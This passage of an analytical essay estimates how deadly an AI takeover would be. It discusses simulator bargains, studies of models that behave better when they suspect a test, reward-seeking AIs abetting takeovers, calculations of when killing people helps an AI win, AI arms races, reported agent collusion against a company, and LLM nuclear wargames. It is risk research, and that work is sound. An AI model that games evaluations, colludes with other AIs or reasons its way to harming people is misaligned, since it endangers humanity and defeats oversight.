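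The simulated humans are a greater moral problem, because the simulators would be creating people to see whether an AI killed them. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors from outside the simulation, or figures that behave like people but feel nothing. If that would let the AI tell it was in a simulation, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them all grateful for having lived, however much they had suffered. He notes that not everyone believes later happiness can make up for every harm.

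Matolcsi can't leave out a real AI in the same way. If his simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it wasn't in one of their simulations. For a similar reason, the plan fails with an AI that is miserable and can't be made happy. Matolcsi thinks decent simulators would never create such a mind, so it could conclude that its world was real and that it could kill everyone with impunity. He would rather accept this gap than create such a mind, and he considers the case unlikely.

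Some AIs would also want rewards that nobody should give them. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi might offer it thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. If it wanted something worse and wouldn't compromise, it would have no reason to cooperate.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers can't observe how an AI behaves after taking over the world, but they can check whether current models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study that searched models' written reasoning for signs that they believed they were in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The study found that these signs could become more common during training. It also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test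 than when they believed they weren't.

This supports one step in Matolcsi's argument, since it suggests that an AI can behave better because it thinks someone is watching. But the models suspected that their developers were running an ordinary test, which was true, and their training had given them plenty of reason to expect one. Simulators from another universe are a much stranger idea. The models also gave up very little by behaving well, while Matolcsi's AI would have to alter itself permanently. And the study could detect only suspicions that the models wrote down.

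The same result could count against the scheme. A model that learns to recognise tests is also learning to recognise when it isn't in one. A commenter on Nelson's proposal compared this to the engine software that some car makers used to cut pollution only during emissions tests. Matolcsi's plan works only if the AI never becomes confident that it has left the laboratory, at least until it has rewritten itself. He thinks the simulators could ensure this by tampering with the AI's senses or even its thoughts. Another commenter on Nelson's proposal noted that a mind that has only lived in a simulation doesn't know how detailed reality should look.

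Later research examines why models behave well in tests. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* includes the unresolved question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The case that they are is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. Such a model would have no reason to keep behaving well after a takeover unless it thought the test might still be running.

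### Who else could offer a reward

An AI that might spare people for a distant reward might also do dangerous things for one. Alex Mallen examines this danger in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which Redwood Research published in February 2026. A reward-seeker is an AI that mainly wants to score well by whatever standard decides its reward. Developers who hope to control it through its rewards might fail, because somebody else could reward it much later for what it does today, or could be running its world as a simulation. Mallen calls an AI that responds to either possibility "remotely-influenceable".

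The AI may have no idea which distant party to please. Mallen argues that this uncertainty doesn't make it safe, because it still has to act, and if distant rewards seem more important than local ones, it may not do what its developers want. In the case he calls "anticipated takeover complicity", it helps with a takeover it expects to happen. It might do so because it hopes the AI that takes over will reward it, or because it thinks it is in a simulation designed to encourage such help.

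Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this speculative, but notes that it could make an AI with no long-term ambitions behave like one plotting to take over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such AIs often want so little that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could easily win them over. This makes them ideal trading partners for Matolcsi's simulators, who could satisfy them with very few resources, but a hostile AI could do so just as easily.

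The hostile AI would also benefit first, since it would want help before the takeover, while Matolcsi's reward comes afterwards. An AI could help with a takeover to please one set of simulators and then spare the survivors to please another. Matolcsi's scheme could also make a takeover more attractive, because it rewards AIs that seize power and then behave well. He proposes an extra rule to prevent this. If a highly capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets its developers change its values, the simulators should save a copy of it from before the change. They would revive this copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to a successor with human values.

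## How conflict would change the death toll

An AI that cares slightly about humans, or hopes for a distant reward for sparing them, has a reason to protect them once it controls the world. That reason would hardly restrain it while it was still fighting for control, because it could lose everything by holding back. Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that a motive would have to be much stronger, perhaps one of the AI's highest priorities, to prevent many of the deaths in the fighting.

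Let m be the value the AI places on people's survival, as a fraction of everything it would win, and let Δ be the amount by which killing a large number of them would raise its chance of winning. The AI gains by killing them if

Δ > m

If m is one billionth, the AI would kill to raise its chance of winning from 60% to 61%. It would do the same if m were one thousandth, the smallest value Greenblatt calls a large motive.

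An AI with a decisive advantage would win whatever it did, so Δ is close to zero and a small motive to spare humans may be enough. For a weak AI fighting humans, Δ could be many percentage points. It could also be large for a powerful AI at war with another AI, even if humans were helpless, because stopping to protect them might let the rival win.

An AI might also win without securing complete control. Greenblatt thinks that exterminating most people could then improve its odds of staying in power, if only slightly. Even a slight improvement might outweigh its motive to spare them. If the survivors had a one-in-a-million chance of overthrowing the AI, and m was one billionth, it would gain a thousand times more by killing them than it would lose. The motive would save them only if the AI could make itself safe in some other way, such as by policing them, which Christiano and Shulman think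 would take few resources.

### Whether killing people would help an AI win

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. It may have no other way to be sure they aren't a threat. It may also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

But mass killing could make an AI less likely to win. Before the killing started, many people might not know they had an enemy, and governments might still be arguing about whether AI was dangerous. A massacre would settle the argument and give them a reason to unite. The AI would also lose people who had been working for it, knowingly or not.

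Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of taking over quietly. It could instead launch an attack that would end all resistance with probability a. If the attack failed, people would unite against the AI and it would win only 10% of the time. By attacking, it would win with probability

a + 0.1(1 − a)

This is more than 60% only if a is above about 56%. An AI that cared nothing for people would therefore leave them alone if it thought its attack had a 50% chance of working, but kill them if it thought the chance was 70%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and the chance could change as AIs became more capable.

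A weak AI may also still depend on human workers. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. The danger would be greatest if the AI no longer needed human workers but still had reason to fear human armies. That might never happen if robots arrived long after AIs had become strong enough to control people.

### The comparison with coups

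Coups show that a small group can seize a state without killing many people. In April 1974, Portuguese army officers took a single day to overthrow a dictatorship more than forty years old, and only a handful of people died. Plotters need soldiers and officials to believe that the coup will succeed. Few people will risk their lives for a government that is about to fall, so the plotters rarely have to defeat the whole army.

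An AI that already ran much of a country's administration, communications and weapons might win in a similar way. Nobody would carry out officials' orders any more, and the officials might have nothing obvious to attack. The AI would gain little by killing them.

But the leaders of a coup want a country to govern, so they still need people afterwards to pay taxes, run the trains and serve in the army. An AI might need people for only a few years, until it had enough robots to replace them. The comparison with coups is therefore a reason to expect fewer deaths during a takeover, but it doesn't help much in predicting what would happen afterwards.

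Some coups also end in massacres. After a failed coup in Indonesia in 1965, the army and its allies killed at least several hundred thousand people they linked to the Communist Party. Most of the victims had nothing to do with the plot. The army was securing its hold on power, and Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill people for the same reason after an incomplete victory.

### How many deaths would be useful

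Killing 90% of people wouldn't necessarily help an AI three times as much as killing 30%. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in a few years, and England and France were at war again within a decade. So losing 30% of the population wouldn't necessarily end organised resistance, although a modern economy might cope less well than medieval villages did. Killing 90% would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population around 1750, but few governments would still function.

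An AI that had to stop every government from fighting might therefore gain much more by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%. An AI that mainly needed to prevent a second superintelligence would gain little from the extra deaths, because very few people can build advanced AI and they couldn't continue for long without a working chip industry.

The AI might also be unable to control how many people die. Nobody could reliably stop a pandemic or a nuclear war after it had killed 30% of people, so an AI that wanted to limit the deaths might still cause far more than it needed to.

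Killing the last few survivors would bring the AI the least military benefit, because scattered groups in remote places would hardly threaten it, and it would have to find them first. War is therefore more likely to cause mass death than extinction. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average but causes extinction only 5% of the time. A commenter on Soares's post first called it unlikely that a war between humans and AIs would kill more than 99% of people, then changed "unlikely" to "unclear".

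RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in 2025 of how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction, but not whether it would try.

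They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The war would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland. They considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

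According to Vermeer, to cause extinction an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The study is good evidence against assuming that any AI at war with humanity could easily kill everyone. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover, when the AI would no longer need to hide. Industrial expansion could also make Earth uninhabitable, even if no AI aimed at extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI would be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. It also pointed out that past genocides needed little technology once the killers were in control, and that an AI could make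 one part of the population kill another. If so, an AI with human allies could still kill everyone else.

### Failed attempts and many rogue AIs

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought it at least feasible that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity would be too weak to succeed, so an all-powerful AI might appear only after a near miss. A weak AI might attack despite poor odds if, for example, it expected its developers to replace it next month and preferred a 5% chance of winning to no chance.

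Greenblatt expects more deaths if there are many rogue AIs, because it is then more likely that at least one would gain from killing on a huge scale. If each of 20 rogue AIs independently had a 5% chance of gaining from it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. More AIs also make it more likely that at least one is kind, but a kind AI can protect people only if it can stop the others. A weak AI could start a pandemic that a stronger, kinder one couldn't undo.

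A failed attack might save lives later if it frightened governments into controlling AI more strictly. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if AIs eventually took over. One example would be better pandemic monitoring, which Vermeer recommends.

### Races between AIs

In his comment, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He thought people could also die because an AI didn't care about them at all, but he considered that less likely. This ranking follows from his view that slight concern for people is fairly probable. An AI with slight concern would spare people if it had time, but in a war it might have to expand as fast as possible or seize resources that people needed to live.

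A few days' delay barely changes how much the AIs can eventually reach in total, but it can greatly change how they divide it. A lone AI that waits a month loses about one part in 66 billion of the galaxies it could reach. Now suppose two equally large AIs each double in size every month. If one stops growing for a month while it shelters people, the other becomes twice as large. The first AI's share falls from a half to a third, and stays there if both keep doubling afterward. It has lost a third of what it would have had, about 22 billion times the proportion that the lone AI loses.

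More generally, if both AIs double in size every d days and one waits for t days, its share becomes

1 / (1 + 2^(t/d))

| Time to double in size | Share after waiting a day | Share after waiting a week | Share after waiting 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.95% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 49.4% | 46% | 33% |
| 1 week | 47.5% | 33% | 4.9% |
| 1 day | 33% | 0.8% | about 1 in a billion |

Even if the AIs took a year to double in size, one that waited a day would lose about a thousandth of its share. That is a million times the loss an AI would accept if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources.

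With monthly doubling, an AI that waits a month loses a sixth of everything the two AIs could reach, whatever its rival does. Waiting reduces its share from a half to a third if the rival keeps growing, and from two thirds to a half if the rival also waits. Without an agreement, an AI would therefore wait only if it valued people's survival more than it valued that sixth. Both could race even if they would rather both wait, which would leave each with its half and lose them almost nothing.

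The example assumes that the AIs keep doubling until they have divided everything worth having. The delay would matter less if both soon slowed down for lack of space or materials, and more if the larger AI could conquer the smaller one and take its share.

One ambitious AI could be enough to start a race to expand. Greenblatt points out that some AIs might not want rapid expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. But expansion would still happen if others wanted it, unless the AIs reached an agreement or the reluctant ones fought to prevent it.

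### Why Soares expects a short fight

Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected the two of them disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If AIs double in size every month, one with a month's lead is only twice as large as its rival. If they double every day, the same lead makes it about a billion times as large, and the rival can hardly resist.

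A commenter on Soares's post summarised the usual argument for growth this fast. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts. If computers became that efficient, a million such minds would need 20 megawatts, or roughly $1,000 of electricity an hour. An AI that learned to improve itself could use each improvement to find the next, until it reached physical limits. The commenter found most of this plausible but had not seen a good argument for the last step, that the result would behave like one agent rather than many competing and copying one another's ideas.

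Other participants doubted that growth would be so sudden. One thought that energy, cooling, materials, regulation and competition would each slow an AI down a great deal, and that it couldn't overcome them all within days. Another expected AIs to take a little over three years to go from doing 20% of AI research to doing all of it. Based on a model, this commenter estimated that AIs would then approach the physical limits of intelligence on human supercomputers in about six months, but didn't take that figure very seriously. On this kind of timetable, rivals a few months apart could both be serious contenders.

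Faster growth would help people only by ending the race sooner, not by making it less dangerous while it lasted. Sheltering people might take only hours or days if technology improved very suddenly, but rivals would also be growing faster. If sheltering people always took as long as one doubling, the AI that did it would end up with a third of the total, whether the doubling took a day or a month.

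Soares doesn't think a short fight would save people, because he expects the winner to be indifferent to them and to kill them afterwards. A winner that cared slightly about people, however, would soon have a decisive advantage and could safely wait a month. Someone who agreed with Soares about how quickly one AI would win, and with Christiano about how often AIs would care, could be more hopeful than either of them.

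### Allies and agreements

Rival AIs would have a strong reason to negotiate, since Fearon's theory implies that there is usually some division that both sides prefer to war. To stop racing, though, each would need to know that the other wasn't secretly growing. They might be able to inspect each other's factories, but they might not trust what they saw.

Even if the AIs reached an agreement, it would protect people only if at least one of the AIs wanted that. The commenter who expected growth to take years thought that several AIs would very probably cooperate to disempower humans, even if they were in conflict with one another. The commenter compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other but still conquered much of the world.

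Colonial history also shows how a rivalry can protect people for a while. In the eighteenth century, Britain and France competed for Native American allies and gave them gifts to keep their support. Once Britain defeated France in North America, its commander there cut back the gifts, which helped provoke a new war in 1763. An AI at war might similarly protect people who controlled land, factories or soldiers that it needed. It would have less reason to do so after it won, or once machines could replace them.

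There is already evidence that AI agents can work together against their developer's wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. These agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show that rival AIs would cooperate as easily.

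### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they compromise or escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment with five models. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack and lasted 14 simulated days. Eight AI agents, each representing a different nation, chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the escalations.

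In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed wargame in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then privately chose their actual one, which could differ. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

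Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini once deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out nuclear war. In 268 cases where Payne could see what happened after a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. At most they reduced the violence. This is discouraging evidence about whether AIs would settle their conflicts by agreement. But these games rewarded winning and always ended with a winner, so the models had less reason to compromise than real rivals who could both survive.

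GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. Still, an AI that expected to be replaced soon would also face a deadline, so its restraint in a test without one might be a poor guide to what it would do.

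Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game, and found them much less likely to choose nuclear weapons. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether a country should escalate a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

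The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. For three of the eight models, the share rose when the researchers told them that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

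The contrast with Payne's results suggests that much of the escalation in his games came from models reacting to an opponent over many turns, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and different choices. The answers to single questions were also unstable. The five runs differed only in the order of the options, yet all five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

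In these experiments, the models advised or acted for countries. None was trying to preserve itself or take over the world, and no real person could die. The results weaken the assumption that AIs would naturally avoid a destructive conflict, but we can't infer from them how many people an AI would kill to win one.

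## The published probabilities and how far to trust them

Few people have put a number on how deadly an AI takeover would be, and their estimates are often of different things. Christiano gave his in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where another commenter gave a similar estimate and later revised it. Greenblatt published his in September 2025 in his notes for Redwood Research. John Clark Levin replied to him on LessWrong in 2026 with a much higher figure. All the estimates in the table assume that a takeover has happened.

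| Who | Year | What the number measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Chance that billions die | about 50% |
| Commenter on Soares's post | 2023 | Chance that more than 99% of people die | 50%, later revised to about 20% |
| The same commenter | 2023 | Chance that more than half of people die | about 40%, after the revision |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Chance of extinction within 300 years | about 25% |
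| Greenblatt | 2025 | Expected fatalities | about 50% |
| Levin | 2026 | Expected fatalities | about 89% |

Yudkowsky and Soares give no precise figure, but their phrase "overwhelmingly more likely" suggests that theirs would be higher than any of these.

The commenter first thought that two thirds of the cases in which more than 99% of people died would end in extinction, which made extinction about 33% likely. If that proportion still held after the revision, the chance of extinction fell to about 13%. The commenter may have been Greenblatt, who took part in the same thread, so these rows shouldn't count as independent support for his later estimate.

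Christiano's 50% is also ambiguous. He first applied it to billions of deaths, but in a later exchange he defended a 50% chance of "killing everyone" as a better guess than 95%. Both figures can be right only if takeovers that kill billions almost always kill everyone. He was probably speaking loosely, since his point was that the outcome is far from certain.

### Levin's 89%

Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He doesn't show how he gets from these to 89%, but the figure fits if every future with more than 1% of people dead is a takeover, no other future is, and half of people die on average in the intermediate cases:

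(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

On this reading, he has assumed that no takeover leaves almost everyone alive. If takeovers in which hardly anyone died made up ten of the 63 percentage points, expected fatalities would fall to 33/47, or about 70%.

He compares the likely outcomes to fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill a middling share. He also thinks people would fight desperately if an AI were about to boil the oceans, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids would keep deaths low for a while, but deaths would soar once they failed.

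These are good reasons to expect fewer intermediate outcomes than Greenblatt does, but weaker reasons to expect extinction in particular. If Christiano and Shulman are right that a dominant AI could police everyone with few resources, it could defeat human resistance without exterminating anyone.

### Estimates that don't assume a takeover

Barnett's 5% chance of extinction doesn't belong in the table because it is conditional on transformative AI arriving, not on a takeover. If he thought a takeover was 50% likely, his figure would imply a 10% chance that a takeover kills everyone, but if he thought it was 10% likely, that chance would be 50%. So someone optimistic about AI overall could still be more pessimistic than Greenblatt about whether humans would survive a takeover.

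*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked how likely various outcomes would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, arrived. The median answer was 15% both for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and for disempowerment without mass loss of life. Twelve people answered the first question, but only five to seven answered the second.

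If both outcomes count as takeovers, the two medians suggest that about half of takeovers involve mass death, much as Christiano thought. This inference is fragile because different people answered the two questions, and an AI could kill many people without taking over. One respondent put disempowerment at 60% and catastrophe much lower, which would imply that most takeovers don't involve mass death.

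### How Greenblatt reaches his numbers

Greenblatt's estimate is the only one in the table with enough detail to rebuild. He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether because it cares or because someone else would compensate it. He also gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or racing a rival. That leaves

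0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Since a large motive would usually overcome impatience or a race, he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the share of takeovers in which people are spared to about 72%. Some AIs may not want rapid expansion at all, and this helps a little more.

His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. Half of that average comes from extinction, and the rest is split about equally between other cases of mass death and cases in which fewer people die.

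He then adds the other two causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no estimate, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt doesn't show how he combines the rows. If the causes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

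1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

which is close to his rounded figure of 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected fatalities are

25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

The 35% figure is also consistent with the estimates for each cause. Leaving out extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover itself about 21%, and active motives perhaps 3%. If these are independent, together they kill about 36%.

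His conclusions therefore follow from his inputs. Doubling the chance that an AI deliberately causes extinction, from 4% to 8%, would raise the total only from 22% to 26%. Doubling the 5% for the takeover itself would raise it to 27%. Someone who thought the fighting alone had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but accepted his other inputs, would get 59%. But people dispute the 85% most.

### If AIs rarely have a motive to spare people

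One reader of Greenblatt's notes shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that an AI would care "even a little" at no more than 10–15%. The reader estimated 1% for trade with other branches, 5–10% for trade with aliens and 1% for preferences from training. These add up to 7–12%, slightly below the stated range.

To see how much this matters, recall the formula (1 − c) + ck, where c is the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people and k the chance that everyone dies anyway. Greenblatt's c is 85%. To get his total of 25%, k must be about 12%:

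0.15 + (0.85 × 0.12) ≈ 25%

If c is 10–15% and k is unchanged, the chance of extinction rises to 87–91%. If 35% of people still die in the remaining takeovers, expected fatalities rise to 91–94%. Changing c alone is therefore enough to move from Greenblatt's view to something close to Yudkowsky's.

The calculation assumes that an AI with no motive to spare people always kills everyone. This fits what Greenblatt says about expansion, but he doesn't say how much of his 15% chance of extinction comes from AIs with no such motive and how much from AIs whose motive is too weak. In his estimate, three fifths of the cases in which expansion kills a large fraction of people end in extinction. If that proportion held regardless of the AI's motives, replacing the 85% would raise the chance of extinction to only about 53%, although most people would still die.

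It also assumes Greenblatt's ratio of large to small motives, because his 30% chance of a large motive is impossible if only 10–15% of AIs have any motive at all. Even if no motives were large, the chance of extinction would change by only about a percentage point.

Finally, the calculation keeps the probabilities of the other causes of death fixed, but the reader might change those too. The reader thought an AI with some trace of human-related goals would almost always end up running crude simulated humans that constantly praised it. Someone who expects this should probably also raise Greenblatt's 8% estimate for AIs that want something harmful from people.

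### How much confidence the numbers can bear

Nobody can check forecasts about AI takeovers against a track record, because no takeover has happened, and if one killed everybody, nobody would be left to check. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a quarter of them.

The inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt is open about this. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He also writes that he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for a small motive in detail, so his most important number comes with little argument. His 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons covers less than half of the 85%. If the AI's own concern and outside compensation are independent, outside parties would have to supply a motive about 77% of the time to make up the rest:

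1 − (0.65 × 0.23) ≈ 85%

He gave the 35% later, so the two numbers may not be exactly consistent. Still, his estimate seems to depend heavily on aliens, simulators or humans in other branches, the parties we know least about.

Forecasters also have to consider which AIs take over. Suppose half of 100 powerful AIs care slightly about people. If ten of the 50 caring AIs take over, and 30 of the 50 indifferent ones do, only a quarter of the takeovers are by AIs that care. A forecaster who assumed the share was half, because half of all the AIs care, would be far too optimistic. The reader who proposed 10–15% made a similar argument, that developers who got an AI to care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

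The steps can also depend on each other because they share a cause. For example, a rushed race between companies might make AIs care less about people, increase the number of rival AIs and make a takeover more violent. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent would then underestimate the chance that everything goes well or everything goes badly.

The forecasts may also miss possibilities that nobody has listed. Levin thinks forecasters wrongly assume that a rogue AI would calculate sensibly. When today's models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world and makes it kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This story seems unlikely, but allowing for unlisted possibilities can still change the total. If there is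 a 20% chance that Greenblatt's model leaves out something decisive, and extinction is then 50% likely, his 25% estimate rises to 30%.

Such numbers can be unstable. The commenter on Soares's post was asked why the estimate for the death of more than 99% of people was as high as 50%, replied that it felt more like a third "today", and revised it to 20%. No new experiment or event explained the change. It would be unwise to treat a gap between 25% and 40% as a real disagreement when one person's estimate can move further than that after some more thought.

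### Reference classes

Forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened and then adjust for the details of the case. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman AI. His starting estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them.

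Much of this range comes from what he compares AI to. If superhuman AI resembles a newly arrived intelligent species, the relevant figure is the share of other species that die out as a result. His estimates of that share run from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. If AI is instead one more alleged threat to human existence, like asteroids or engineered pandemics, the average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower.

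Past inventions give another answer. People have invented many things that might have seemed threatening in advance, and none has wiped them out. With a common statistical starting assumption, the estimated chance of extinction from the next such invention is

0.5 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of past ones. Seven past inventions give about 6%, and 80 give about 0.6%, which is roughly the range Freitas-Groff found. The result therefore depends on whether all explosives, say, count as one invention or many. The record is also biased, because nobody could be here to count an invention that had killed everyone.

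Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that the objection is informative but doesn't find it very damaging, since some comparisons are more plausible than others, and knowing which ones a high or low estimate depends on is useful. That is a fair defence of using them as a starting point, but a range from 0.01% to 17% is too wide to help much in settling an argument.

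These are also estimates of extinction after superhuman AI arrives, not after it takes over. He separately estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, and got averages of about 16% to 26%. Dividing the average chance of extinction, roughly 0.03% to 4%, by this share doesn't give the chance of extinction after a takeover. The result would be somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, but the calculation wrongly treats AI control of a quarter of the world's resources as a one-in-four chance of a takeover.

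A better comparison would use only cases in which one group had already taken full control of another. Human conquests fit poorly, because the conquerors usually needed workers and rarely made the land uninhabitable. Humans' treatment of other species avoids some of these problems, but other species did not build humans, whereas people build AI systems and train them on human writing.

### What surveys leave out

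*Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that a survey of thousands of AI experts did not separate extinction from disempowerment, so it may be no better a guide to survival than a poll of a few forum users. Two researchers could each give a 10% chance to "extinction or permanent disempowerment" even if one thinks a takeover would certainly kill everyone and the other thinks it would kill nobody.

Surveying more people wouldn't solve this problem, because the combined answer mostly measures how likely people think a takeover is, and any given answer is compatible with anything from no deaths to universal death. A useful survey would need separate questions about how likely a takeover is, what share of people would die in one, and how likely extinction would be if one happened.

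It would also have to avoid the word "doom". The December 2025 poll offered a scale of possible catastrophes. In one, an AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever. In another, it freezes everyone while Earth overheats, then revives them later. Of 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom, and the poll's organiser concluded that people should say whether their "P(doom)" includes disempowerment. One critic found the questions confused and said that a proper answer would take many hours. The same is probably true of the questions in larger surveys.

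Expertise in building AI may not help much either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, and that the online debate is becoming tribal. Estimating how many people would die after a takeover also requires knowledge of decision theory, cosmology and military strategy as well as machine learning, and few people know much about all of these.

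### Whether the answer should change what people do

Christiano, like Greenblatt, doesn't think much depends on the exact death toll. He wrote that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Both also care about who controls the future. The commenter who lowered the estimate to 20% added that it would be "totally insane" to rely on AIs to spare people.

With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point prevents 20 million expected deaths if takeovers kill 25% of people, and 72 million if they kill 90%. Preventing even 20 million expected deaths would justify an enormous effort.

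The same is true for someone who cares only about extinction. The few people who answered the last question in the December poll gave a median of 1% as the lowest chance of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable. If a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, a 4% chance of takeover is enough to reach that limit. Anyone who thinks a takeover is more likely than that doesn't need to settle whether the fraction is a quarter or nine tenths.

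The answer matters more for choosing between kinds of work. If a takeover is 20% likely, a measure that reduces the average share of people killed in a takeover by one percentage point prevents 16 million expected deaths. If takeovers kill a quarter of people on average, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point prevents 20 million. Protection against pandemics, or research into what makes an AI care about existing people, might then compete with efforts to prevent takeovers.

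In the exchange about "killing everyone", another participant told Christiano that 95% should surely be almost twice as alarming as 50%. Christiano guessed that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought this difference mattered much less than whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

More specifically, the participant worried that readers might imagine that half of takeovers kill everyone and the other half give people long, happy lives in a small utopia. Those readers might prefer that gamble to stopping AI development and dying of old age. Someone else thought a 50% risk would motivate people more than a 90% one, because they would see a better chance of changing the outcome.

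Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the choice between superintelligence and dying of old age. He considers only the interests of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

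(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%.

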